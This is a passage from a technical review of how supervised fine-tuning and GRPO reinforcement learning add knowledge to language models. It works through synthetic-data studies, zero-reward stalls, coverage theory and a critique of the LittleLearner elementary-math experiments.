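Other researchers have changed the data. In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues proposed synthetic continued pretraining, in which a language model turns a small set of documents into a much larger and more varied corpus for further training. Their method, EntiGraph, picks out the people, places and things in a document and writes new texts about how they are related. In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues compared EntiGraph with three other methods on 265 stories of about 6,000 tokens each.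 They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 700 million generated tokens, over 400 times the combined length of the stories, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the stories. With all four methods, accuracy levelled off 4.6% (in relative terms) below that of retrieval, where a system looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

Han and colleagues outperformed retrieval by training a model on both generated documents and generated questions with explained answers. This mixture reached 67.0% accuracy, and focusing each document on a particular question brought the lead over retrieval to 4.4% in relative terms. Questions about unrelated medical records also helped when mixed with documents about the stories, so the model evidently learned from questions, in part, how to recall and apply what it had read on any subject. Because the test questions concern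 the understanding of long stories, the gain goes beyond repeating sentences, but the multiple-choice format makes it hard to tell how far.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model devise its own ways of studying a document, such as building a timeline or explaining a concept by analogy, and trained it on the resulting text. Each text-generating method produced about 4 billion words. The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model.

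| Training | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Financial reports: finding information | Financial reports: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| None, but documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

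Repeating the documents did little, so the variety of the generated text matters more than the number of times the model sees a fact. The model also generated its own training text, and text from a model almost nine times its size did not work better, so the gains don't depend on knowledge from a stronger model. However, Lin and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia facts had appeared several times in the pretraining corpus of every mainstream model. The rise from 7% to 63% shows much better recall, but much of it may be recall of facts the model had already seen in pretraining. Many of the financial questions require calculation or reasoning, and on the full set the model did considerably better when given the documents than after training on text generated from them.

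### New procedures

A procedure is useful only if the model can apply it to new problems, so memorising demonstrations isn't enough. A common view, which goes back to Chu and colleagues (2025), is that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes this, citing weaknesses in the underlying experiments. Chu and colleagues trained only briefly, another group used demonstrations of uneven quality, and many experiments used small or early base models. Many comparisons also measured how well a model kept its old abilities, which is different from learning new ones. The common view therefore rests on particular training runs, and longer training on better demonstrations may give different results.

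Programming offers a more direct test, because some models were pretrained on almost no code. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The talkie-lm team's model page, *talkie 13b*, also lists a second model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on modern web text. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned both models on the same 100,000 records of an agent repairing software, then tested them on 446 real programming problems.

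The 1930 model solved 4.48% of the problems on average (about 20), and its modern twin solved 5.75% (about 26). The difference is within the noise, since the 1930 model's score varied between 16 and 23 problems across runs. Some modern text may have leaked into the older corpus, but hardly enough to teach software repair. SFT therefore taught a procedure that pretraining had left out almost entirely, and the model could apply it to problems outside its demonstrations.

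The near tie between the twins is weaker evidence because both models failed on about 95% of the problems, and a test this hard could easily hide a real advantage from web pretraining. The fine-tuning was also extensive, running for 2,016 steps on eight processors with sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. If each processor handled one full sequence per step, the model processed about a billion tokens, far more than in LIMA's 1,000 examples.

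### Relearning a subject after filtering

The talkie twins were trained on almost entirely different text. For a narrower comparison, researchers can remove a single subject from an otherwise modern corpus and then teach it again. Rathi and Radford did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used a classifier to find medical text in FineWeb-Edu, the source of LittleLearner's corpus, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without that text. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their results in most other subjects hardly changed.

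Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical research articles until they predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. This took a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining, and the fraction was smaller for larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents from FineWeb-Edu and found that a little fine-tuning closed the gap in prediction.

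Both pairs of researchers defined recovery as matching the unfiltered models' loss on medical articles, which isn't enough to show that SFT can easily replace missing exposure. A model can lower this loss by learning how such articles are worded and organised, and predicting the typical phrases of a clinical report requires much less medical knowledge than answering a patient's question. The standard was also modest, because the unfiltered models were small and had limited medical knowledge.

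The filtered models also began with some relevant knowledge, because filtering out whole documents left medical remarks in texts about other subjects, and biology remained in the corpus. When Rathi and Radford instead removed individual medical words and phrases, relearning took noticeably more text. The quick recovery after document filtering therefore probably came partly from medicine that the filter had missed and partly from related knowledge that the new material could build on.

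### A short run and renewed pretraining

Pretraining and SFT reduce the same kind of loss, so there is no sharp line between a long fine-tuning run and more pretraining. The two differ in the amount and variety of text, in how far each step moves the weights, and in whether general text accompanies the new material. All of these differences mattered when Lin and colleagues tried to teach more documents at once. With ordinary fine-tuning settings, recall of the original facts fell substantially when they used four times as many Wikipedia articles, and fell further with sixteen times as many.

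Lin and colleagues reversed the decline by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, by a factor of 30 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining data. Recall of the original facts recovered even though the number of training steps on those facts stayed the same. Lin and colleagues cannot yet explain why general text helps a model absorb specific facts. It may restore abilities that the larger adjustments had damaged, or it may make the weights easier to change.

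The final model trained for four passes on a trillion tokens generated from 6 million Wikipedia articles and a trillion tokens of ordinary data. Its accuracy on a test of obscure facts rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to that of a model more than 80 times its size. The 8 trillion tokens of training are more than half of what the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on. Training on this scale is effectively pretraining, and mid-training lies somewhere between it and a short fine-tuning run.

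Each fact takes a lot of text to learn, even on a smaller scale. Han and colleagues' 700 million tokens, all about 265 stories, would make up almost 1% of LittleLearner's corpus. Larger models need less text. Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model needs generated text about 100 times as long as the stories, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 800 times. A small model that fails to learn a subject from a few thousand demonstrations may therefore have had too little text, so its failure doesn't show that SFT cannot teach the subject.

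A large gain from a short fine-tuning run is usually a sign that the model already had most of what it needed. When the gain comes from a long run on varied material, the demonstrations are a likely source of new knowledge. To find out what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, researchers have to measure the model's abilities again after fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model rather than the base model.

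## How GRPO changes a model, and why it stalls when every answer is wrong

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced the GRPO algorithm. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the answers sampled for the same question, which saves memory and computation.

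### One update

For each question, the current model writes a group of G complete answers. With an outcome reward, a checker gives answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage, which measures how well it did relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one answer out of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each wrong answer has −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26. With eight correct answers, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a correct answer has much more influence when it is rare.

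The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative one. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so if a model makes a mistake in the last line of a solution, the update also makes the correct lines before it less probable.

Developers may take several optimisation steps on the same group, and the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO limits this by tracking, for each token, the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. It then maximises the average over tokens of

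min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL,

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token from a correct answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. *DeepSeekMath* used only one step per group, at which point ρ is still 1, so clipping should have had no effect there.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized, and *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. With 64 answers per question and about 144,000 questions, GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but did not improve pass@k, as one would expect from amplification.

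### When no answer is correct

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too. To avoid dividing by zero, developers either set the advantages to zero or, as in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), add a small constant to the denominator. Either way, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, which leaves only the KL penalty. This penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can even cause unlearning on hard questions.

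When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are also all zero, but *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that in this case the model has already found the correct answer.

If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, this gives:

| Chance that one answer is correct (p) | Groups with at least one correct answer | Average number of groups per such group |
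|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

At p = 0.0001, the model has to write about 10,000 answers for each update that contains a success. Larger groups do not reduce that number, because when p is this small, doubling the number of answers in a group only roughly doubles its chance of containing a success. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone success in a group of 16 count about four times as much, but that hardly makes up for hundreds of groups without one.

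An algorithm could instead lower the probability of all 16 wrong answers, but that probability would shift to other answers, nearly all of which are wrong too. Knowing that a few answers are wrong gives very little information about which one is right.

Training can stall on one question without stalling the whole run. With 2,000 questions at p = 0.0001, about three groups per pass would contain a success. Qu's model for digit strings started from a similar position and still learned its task. Learning from so few successes is possible only if a success on one problem also helps with others.

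*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared the share of problems on which every rollout was wrong with relative test performance at the same checkpoints. The correlation was −0.86, so performance tended to be worse when that share was higher. But a weaker model also fails on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the lack of reward caused the poor results.

Zero reward also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to stop models from revealing a chosen algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They rewarded readable answers that did not disclose it. Almost every answer earned zero at first, so they added supervised fine-tuning on refusals before GRPO. Chat models can write refusals, but these models almost never refused when asked about a standard algorithm.

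### Zero probability and very small probability

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, give a strict version of the amplification view. They say a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability other than zero. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the reference model,

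p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. The argument is valid, but exact zeros hardly ever occur, so by this definition nearly every model has the capacity to answer nearly every question.

In theory, then, a very small probability is quite different from zero. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, though the exact factor would differ in GRPO because it rescales its rewards. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would become almost certain. The KL penalty therefore doesn't keep the model from learning such an answer.

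In practice, the obstacle is sampling the correct answer at all. If its probability is one in a trillion, a run with a million groups of 16 samples has a 0.0016% chance of producing it even once. For any realistic amount of training, the chance is effectively zero unless something else makes the answer more probable first.

Sampling settings can even rule out solutions that have a positive probability under the model. *DeepSeekMath* used nucleus sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before each draw, so a solution that needs one of the discarded tokens can't appear in training.

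### How solved problems help with unsolved ones

A model can become more likely to give an answer it has never sampled, because it uses the same weights for every question. An update that makes it search more systematically on one problem may also affect its answers to problems it has never solved.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, demonstrated this with a search puzzle. The model sees a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of ten nodes each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved this version, and training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, left its success rate at zero. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. All four methods worked on a small version with three short branches, which the model already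 solved about 20% of the time before RL.

Prakash and Buvanesh then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes. With no change to the algorithm, the model learned these and then solved about 85% of the hard ones. Even a model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. None of its updates came from a hard problem, so the whole gain must have come through the shared weights.

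Other easy problems did not help. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails on a graph with ten. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Easier problems therefore help only if they require the same procedure as the hard ones.

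Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of this effect in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They analyse a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that has to apply L operations in the right order. It already performs each operation perfectly and only has to learn which one comes next. When L exceeds a critical length, an outcome reward gives a nearly random model almost no gradient, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as L grows. Supervised fine-tuning can work beyond this length because demonstrations show the intermediate steps.

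When the training problems vary in length, the model learns the short ones first, which makes slightly longer ones solvable. Progress is steady if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before. If the gaps are large, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths. With large gaps, the model went for long periods without solving some of the harder problems, or never improved on them.

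### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how much training reinforcement learning needs, depending on the base model. To make the calculation possible, they use a simplified language model that writes answers of N tokens, choosing each token from k options. A fixed function φ converts the question, the answer so far and a candidate token into a list of numbers called features. The candidate's score is a weighted sum of these features, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights. In a real model, this would mean freezing every layer except the last.

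Under the paper's assumptions, each question has exactly one correct answer, and some setting of the weights always scores the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ. A perfect solution therefore exists, and a larger γ makes it easier to learn.

Their training rule is simpler than GRPO. The model samples an answer, and if the answer is correct, a training step makes it more probable. If the answer is wrong, the model stays the same. Each update is therefore the same as a step of supervised fine-tuning, except that the model had to find the demonstration itself.

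If the correct answer has likelihood α, finding it takes about 1/α attempts on average. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, with suitable exploration, the number of scored answers needed to reduce the error to ε grows as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is 100 if the base model finds the correct answer once in 100 attempts, and a million if it finds it once in a million. They also show that, in the worst case, no other method that relies on outcome rewards can do much better.

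The barrier appears on questions where the base model does no better than random guessing. If an answer has N tokens and each token has k options, a random answer is correct with probability 1/k^N. With 32 options and 128 tokens, the values used in one experiment, that is about one in 10¹⁹³. The expected number of attempts needed to find a correct answer therefore grows exponentially with the answer's length.

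The likelihood quantile measures how this affects a whole set of questions. For an error target ε, it is the likelihood of the correct answer at the edge of the hardest fraction ε of questions. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer 1% of the time on 90% of questions and guesses at random on the other 10%. Reducing the error to 15% takes a manageable number of attempts, because the model can get all the hardest questions wrong and still meet the target. Reducing it to 5% requires solving some of them, which in the worst case takes an exponential number of attempts.

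A better pretraining algorithm does not remove the barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, if there are too few pretraining examples to reach an error of ε directly, the likelihood quantile at ε is no better than chance. With enough examples to raise the quantile, pretraining alone would already reach roughly that error. The large gains in pass@1 from reinforcement learning show that real models have more room for improvement than in this worst case.

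Step-by-step rewards, also called process rewards, keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially. If a checker indicates after each token whether the answer is correct so far, the model can settle one token before moving on to the next. It then has to try on the order of k × N tokens, or 4,096 in the example, rather than k^N whole answers. But such a checker has to recognise every correct beginning, so it effectively reveals the solution one token at a time and supplies the knowledge missing from the base model.

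Without such a checker, developers have to estimate whether a step was useful. Two of the methods that failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs do this by completing the answer from different points and comparing the success rates. When no completion succeeds, every step gets the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models to write the completions, which gave some signal on at least half of the steps. The trained model still solved nothing and often ended up repeating characters or words.

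Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested their theory on 32 kinds of artificial questions. For four of these kinds, the base model had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly. It did not improve on any of the four after 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards, whereas process rewards raised the average.

They also compared a real base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with its post-trained version on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model was more reliable overall, but on the hardest problems both had an estimated zero chance of answering correctly. This is weaker evidence for the barrier, because they sampled only 64 answers per problem. A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly would still fail all 64 attempts about a quarter of the time. The comparison also covers all of the model's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

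### Coverage

The model explores only by sampling answers and waiting for a success, which might explain the barrier, but Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that better exploration helps less than one might hope. Their measure, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio of the probability that the ideal model under a KL penalty gives an answer to the probability that the base model gives it. If the ideal model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 9,000, which is roughly the number of samples needed to find it.

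They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can only use the model by sampling from it, and that scores just a small part of all possible answers, needs at least about this many samples, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. In the proof, only one hidden answer earns the reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that answer appears, or it can search through possible weights, which takes exponentially longer as the number of features grows. Clever exploration can reduce the number of answers the algorithm has to score, which helps when scoring is expensive, but the model still has to generate just as many.

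An algorithm can need much less computation if it explores from partly written answers, though Foster and colleagues prove this only under further assumptions. For example, if a solution has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it will write the whole solution only about once in a million attempts. But if it starts from a correct partial solution, it will write the correct next token about half the time.

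Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) connect coverage to pretraining in *The Coverage Principle*. They draw answers from the distribution behind the training data and define the coverage profile as the share that the model makes at least N times less probable than that distribution does. If the share is small, the model can find good answers by sampling about N times and keeping the best. They prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even when its loss is still high. On a graph task, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

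These results assume that the pretraining data already contains good answers to the task with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues think good coverage is unlikely otherwise. Their theory thus explains how exposure to a subject in pretraining can lead a model to produce good answers when sampled, but it doesn't apply to subjects missing from the corpus. They also acknowledge that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown, because they proved coverage necessary only for sampling many answers and keeping the best.

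### How far the theory applies to real models

The main results of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, and of Foster and colleagues, assume fixed features. Foster and colleagues defend this as a starting point, citing some evidence that post-training changes a large model's features very little. But if the features stay fixed, a model that has never seen algebra may have no features that distinguish a correct algebraic step from a wrong one. The assumed margin would then not exist, and even the favourable results would be too optimistic. If training does change the features, solving some problems could make others easier, an effect the theory leaves out.

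The barrier does not seem to come only from fixed features. Huang and colleagues train the part of their transformer that chooses the next operation, and the gradient still vanishes when they train only on long problems.

The worst case also depends on the questions having little in common. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's artificial test, each kind of question lies close to its own axis, at right angles to the others, so learning one kind helps little with the rest. Prakash and Buvanesh's large graphs all require the same search, so the two results are compatible. School mathematics probably lies between the two tests. Solving a Grade 8 equation takes arithmetic from earlier grades, but also rules for rearranging terms, which those grades don't teach.

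The theory is too pessimistic because it assumes a single correct answer. Real checkers usually look only at the final result, which a model can reach in many ways, so α is the combined probability of all of them. The length of an answer also matters less than the formula 1/k^N suggests, because most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before. If a 500-token solution contains five uncertain decisions and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, which is still far more often than if it picked every token at random. However, a checker that looks only at the final result also rewards lucky guesses and faulty reasoning that happens to give the right result.

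None of this work shows that an outcome reward can teach a model an elementary operation it lacks. Huang and colleagues build the elementary operations into their model, and Prakash and Buvanesh's model could already solve small graphs before training. If a problem requires an operation that a model never performs correctly, easier problems will help only if the model sometimes solves them and they involve the same operation or simpler ones that can replace it.

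## Fine-tuning and GRPO on the elementary-school model

Some mathematics problems above Grade 5 need only elementary operations, while others need methods that elementary schools don't teach. LittleLearner's corpus contained almost nothing above Grade 5, so researchers can use the model to test how much GRPO helps with each kind. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both LittleLearner and its control, Unfiltered, then trained them with GRPO and compared their scores on MathCAMPS questions inside and outside the elementary curriculum.

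### The two training stages

The team began with supervised fine-tuning on text that Gemini had rewritten. LittleLearner made one pass through about 46 million tokens, consisting of 108,000 grade-school word problems with worked solutions and 526,000 reading-comprehension questions with answers. The team selected this data with the same filters as the pretraining corpus, so it should have contained no worked solutions to problems above Grade 5. The Unfiltered model trained on an unfiltered version of the same sources, with the same amount of computation.

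The fine-tuning data totaled 46 million tokens, about 0.05% of the size of the pretraining corpus, and only 17% of the examples were mathematical. Its 634,000 examples were ample for teaching a response format, since 1,000 were enough in LIMA to teach one to a pretrained model. But Han and colleagues used up to 700 million tokens to teach a model the content of 265 stories, so 46 million might have been too few to teach Grade 8 mathematics even if LittleLearner's data had covered it.

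After this stage, LittleLearner answered 34.0% of in-scope questions and 6.0% of out-of-scope questions correctly. The released chat model, fine-tuned on a different mix with only 30,000 worked solutions, scored 31.4% in scope, according to the LittleLearner card. The first model was trained on more than three times as many worked solutions but scored only 2.6 percentage points higher. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly drew on arithmetic the model had already learned, though the two mixes also differed in other ways.

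For GRPO, Li and colleagues used word problems from GSM8K and synthetic problems labelled by grade. They generated the synthetic problems with the same software that produces the MathCAMPS test questions, and checked that none appeared in the test. For the in-scope version, they also removed the GSM8K problems that their filters rejected.

GRPO ran in segments of 150 to 300 steps. Between segments, the team restricted the training pool to problems that the current model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, every answer's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the restriction saves computation.

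The team carried out three GRPO runs:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | GRPO questions | Change out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LittleLearner | In scope | In scope | Small gain |
| LittleLearner | In scope | All grades | Small gain |
| Unfiltered | All grades | All grades | Much larger gain |

### What changed after training

Post-training improved both models on in-scope questions, with Unfiltered gaining slightly more. On out-of-scope questions, LittleLearner improved a little and Unfiltered improved a lot, so the gap between them widened. Using GRPO questions from all grades for LittleLearner, rather than only elementary ones, made no observed difference. The paper shows these scores in a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't state the percentages in its text.

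LittleLearner improved on in-scope problems, so a failure of the training does not explain its poor results elsewhere. The choice of questions should also have favoured GRPO, because the training and test problems came from the same generator and the all-grades run included the same types of advanced problem as the test. Under these conditions, a model can do well by learning how the generator phrases its questions, without becoming better at mathematics in general. Some of Unfiltered's large gain may have come from this.

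Li and colleagues describe LittleLearner's out-of-scope results inconsistently. They state in the abstract that the methods they tested "do not raise out-of-scope capabilities", but they report a modest improvement in the results section. Both can be true if the model became more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Many Grade 6 questions need only elementary operations, so greater reliability alone could produce a small gain. But Li and colleagues group all grades above 5 together when discussing these runs, so it is unclear whether the gain came from Grade 6 or Grade 8.

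The paper also doesn't discuss pass@k at large k after GRPO. Before training, Unfiltered solved many more Grade 8 problems than LittleLearner when each had 1,024 attempts. Unfiltered's later gain may therefore come mostly from more consistently solving problems it could already solve occasionally. The team would have to repeat the 1,024-attempt test on the trained models to find out whether either could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

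The finding that advanced questions made no difference to LittleLearner is hard to interpret because it rests on one run with each set of questions. Li and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating a score on many random resamples of the results. Such intervals normally account for variation from the choice of test questions, but not for variation between training runs, which may sample a useful solution early or late by chance.

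A small benefit, such as a real improvement from 6% to 7%, would also be hard to detect. On a test of 1,000 questions with one answer each, a score of 6% has a 95% interval of about 1.5 points on either side. The comparison makes a large benefit from the advanced questions unlikely, but LittleLearner could still have learned a little from them.

### How the same training can widen a gap

With an outcome reward, a weaker model can benefit less from extra training than a stronger one, even though it has more left to learn, because a model improves only where it already produces some correct answers. GRPO had correct answers to reinforce in Unfiltered, which had a 5.1% success rate on the out-of-scope problems, but none in LittleLearner, which never solved them.

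A hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect can be. On a test of 100 advanced problems, a restricted model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 10 problems, and an unrestricted model has the same chance on each of 50. Neither model has a realistic chance of solving its remaining problems. Training then raises each 5% chance to 60% in both models.

| | Problems within reach | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
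|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 10 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Unrestricted model | 50 | 2.5% | 30% |
| Absolute gap | | 2 points | 24 points |
| Ratio | | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Although training had the same effect on every problem within reach, the absolute gap between the unrestricted model's score and the elementary-school model's grew twelvefold. The unrestricted model scored five times as high both before and after training.

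Now suppose the restricted model also learns to solve five problems it could not solve before, and solves each 60% of the time. It then scores 9%. The absolute gap is 21 points, still more than ten times what it was, while the ratio has fallen to 3.3 to 1. The absolute gap has widened even though only the restricted model has gained a new capability. A widening gap in percentage points is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

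The absolute gap and the ratio can also grow together. In the test of single-digit number splitting, for example, Unfiltered's out-of-scope lead grew and the ratio between the scores rose from 4.2 to 5.7. The team reports that the gap widened in the GRPO runs but doesn't specify whether the ratio also grew. Their description of the gains suggests they mean the absolute gap.

Starting success rates cannot explain the whole difference in gains, because Unfiltered also gained slightly more in scope, where the two base models had scored about the same. The cause might be Unfiltered's broader pretraining, its different fine-tuning data, or chance variation between runs, and it may also have contributed to the difference out of scope. But the out-of-scope difference was much larger, as one would expect if most of it came from correct answers Unfiltered was already producing.

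### Does exposure set the ceiling?

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining filter "sets the effective capability ceiling in our tested settings". Their experiment gives good evidence that pretraining exposure strongly affected how much this combination of fine-tuning and GRPO could achieve. It gives much weaker evidence that LittleLearner could not learn Grade 8 mathematics through post-training, because its post-training included no demonstrations of it.

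The team writes that LittleLearner failed to catch up even when it received the same unrestricted post-training data that helped Unfiltered. LittleLearner did get the same GRPO questions, but its fine-tuning data was elementary in both runs. GRPO only scores a model's own answers, so LittleLearner could be trained on advanced questions without being shown how to solve them.

A worked solution to 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 would show how to subtract 2x and then 3 from both sides, leaving 3x = 12, and divide by 3 to get x = 4. LittleLearner could learn this method from a reward only after reaching 4 in some other way. It might try small numbers until it found that 4 makes both sides equal 23, which takes only elementary arithmetic. But it would first have to work out that 5x means five times an unknown number, because the filter had removed equations with letters from its corpus.

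Fine-tuning can teach a model what its pretraining corpus lacks if the demonstrations contain it. The released chat model gives its name as LittleLearner because its developers included examples about its identity. A name is far easier to learn than algebra, but the talkie model trained on pre-1931 text learned some software repair the same way. Li and colleagues present their experiments as tests of injecting new knowledge, yet their fine-tuning examples contained no advanced mathematics.

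Unfiltered and LittleLearner also differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the three runs cannot separate the two effects. The unfiltered fine-tuning sources may have included worked solutions to advanced problems, though the paper doesn't report how many. If they did, some of Unfiltered's out-of-scope gain came from demonstrations that LittleLearner never received.

### Which problems reached the training pool

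LittleLearner may have trained on very few of the advanced GRPO questions, because the team kept only problems that the current model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. Suppose the question set includes 1,000 problems like the ones LittleLearner never solved in 1,024 attempts. Its chance of solving such a problem is probably below 0.3% per attempt, so it has less than a 5% chance of solving each one at least once in 16 attempts. Fewer than 50 of the 1,000 would likely be kept.

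If Unfiltered solved each of these problems 5.1% of the time, about 570 would enter its pool. The real number would be lower, because Unfiltered would solve some of the problems more often than that and others never. Fine-tuning may also have changed both models' success rates. Still, two runs that start with the same list of questions could train on very different problems.

This could explain why LittleLearner's two runs didn't differ. If few advanced problems passed the restriction, both runs used mainly problems the model could solve with elementary methods. LittleLearner's score of 6.0% after fine-tuning doesn't show how many passed. If it had a 6% chance of solving each out-of-scope problem, about 63% of them would enter the pool. If it solved 12% of them half the time and the rest never, only about 12% would. The paper doesn't report what share of the pool came from each grade.

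Problems that LittleLearner never solves would have taught it nothing, but the restriction also excluded some that it solves occasionally. A problem with a 1% success rate has about an 85% chance of being left out of the pool, in which case it contributes nothing to training for at least 150 steps.

Exposure still matters. Unfiltered had more correct answers to reinforce because its corpus covered more mathematics, so the filter on LittleLearner's corpus probably caused most of the difference. It is unclear whether this effect is permanent. If LittleLearner lacks only initial correct answers to reinforce, a modest number of demonstrations might be enough to make GRPO work on advanced problems. If it lacks many of the concepts those answers depend on, it would need much broader training first.

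### What Li and colleagues concede

Li and colleagues limit their finding about the GRPO questions to "the tested post-training budgets". They state the length of each training segment but not the number of segments, so readers cannot judge how long the model had to find rare successes. The training time matters because Qu's experiment with digit strings showed that training can succeed even when the starting success rate is low.

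Their caution about the model's small size also applies here. A larger LittleLearner did no better at Grade 8 before post-training, but the team did not repeat the post-training at other sizes, and Han and colleagues found that larger models need less text to learn new material.

In one passage, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that closing the gap requires "more fundamental changes beyond GRPO", but three runs with one recipe are too few to establish this. Elsewhere they call their results a starting point and propose using LittleLearner to study whether a model can learn higher-grade mathematics through rewards, automatic checkers, self-play and search. They also suggest teaching the model new material, such as negative numbers or algebraic notation, after its elementary training, and measuring how many examples it needs and how much it forgets.

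### Runs that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a version of LittleLearner fine-tuned on worked solutions to advanced problems. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) provides a suitable design. Starting from the same checkpoint of a partly trained model, it compares reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone on correct solutions, and SFT followed by GRPO on the same questions. The first two kinds of training continue until performance stops improving, which reduces the worry that a run was too short.

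For LittleLearner, all three versions would use the same set of Grade 6 to 8 problems, and the test would use new problems that require the same methods. Researchers would measure pass@k at large k after each stage. If the model could sometimes solve Grade 8 problems after SFT and did so reliably after GRPO, the missing demonstrations would explain much of the original failure. If it memorised the solutions but still failed on new problems, even with plenty of varied demonstrations, there would be much stronger evidence that pretraining sets a limit.

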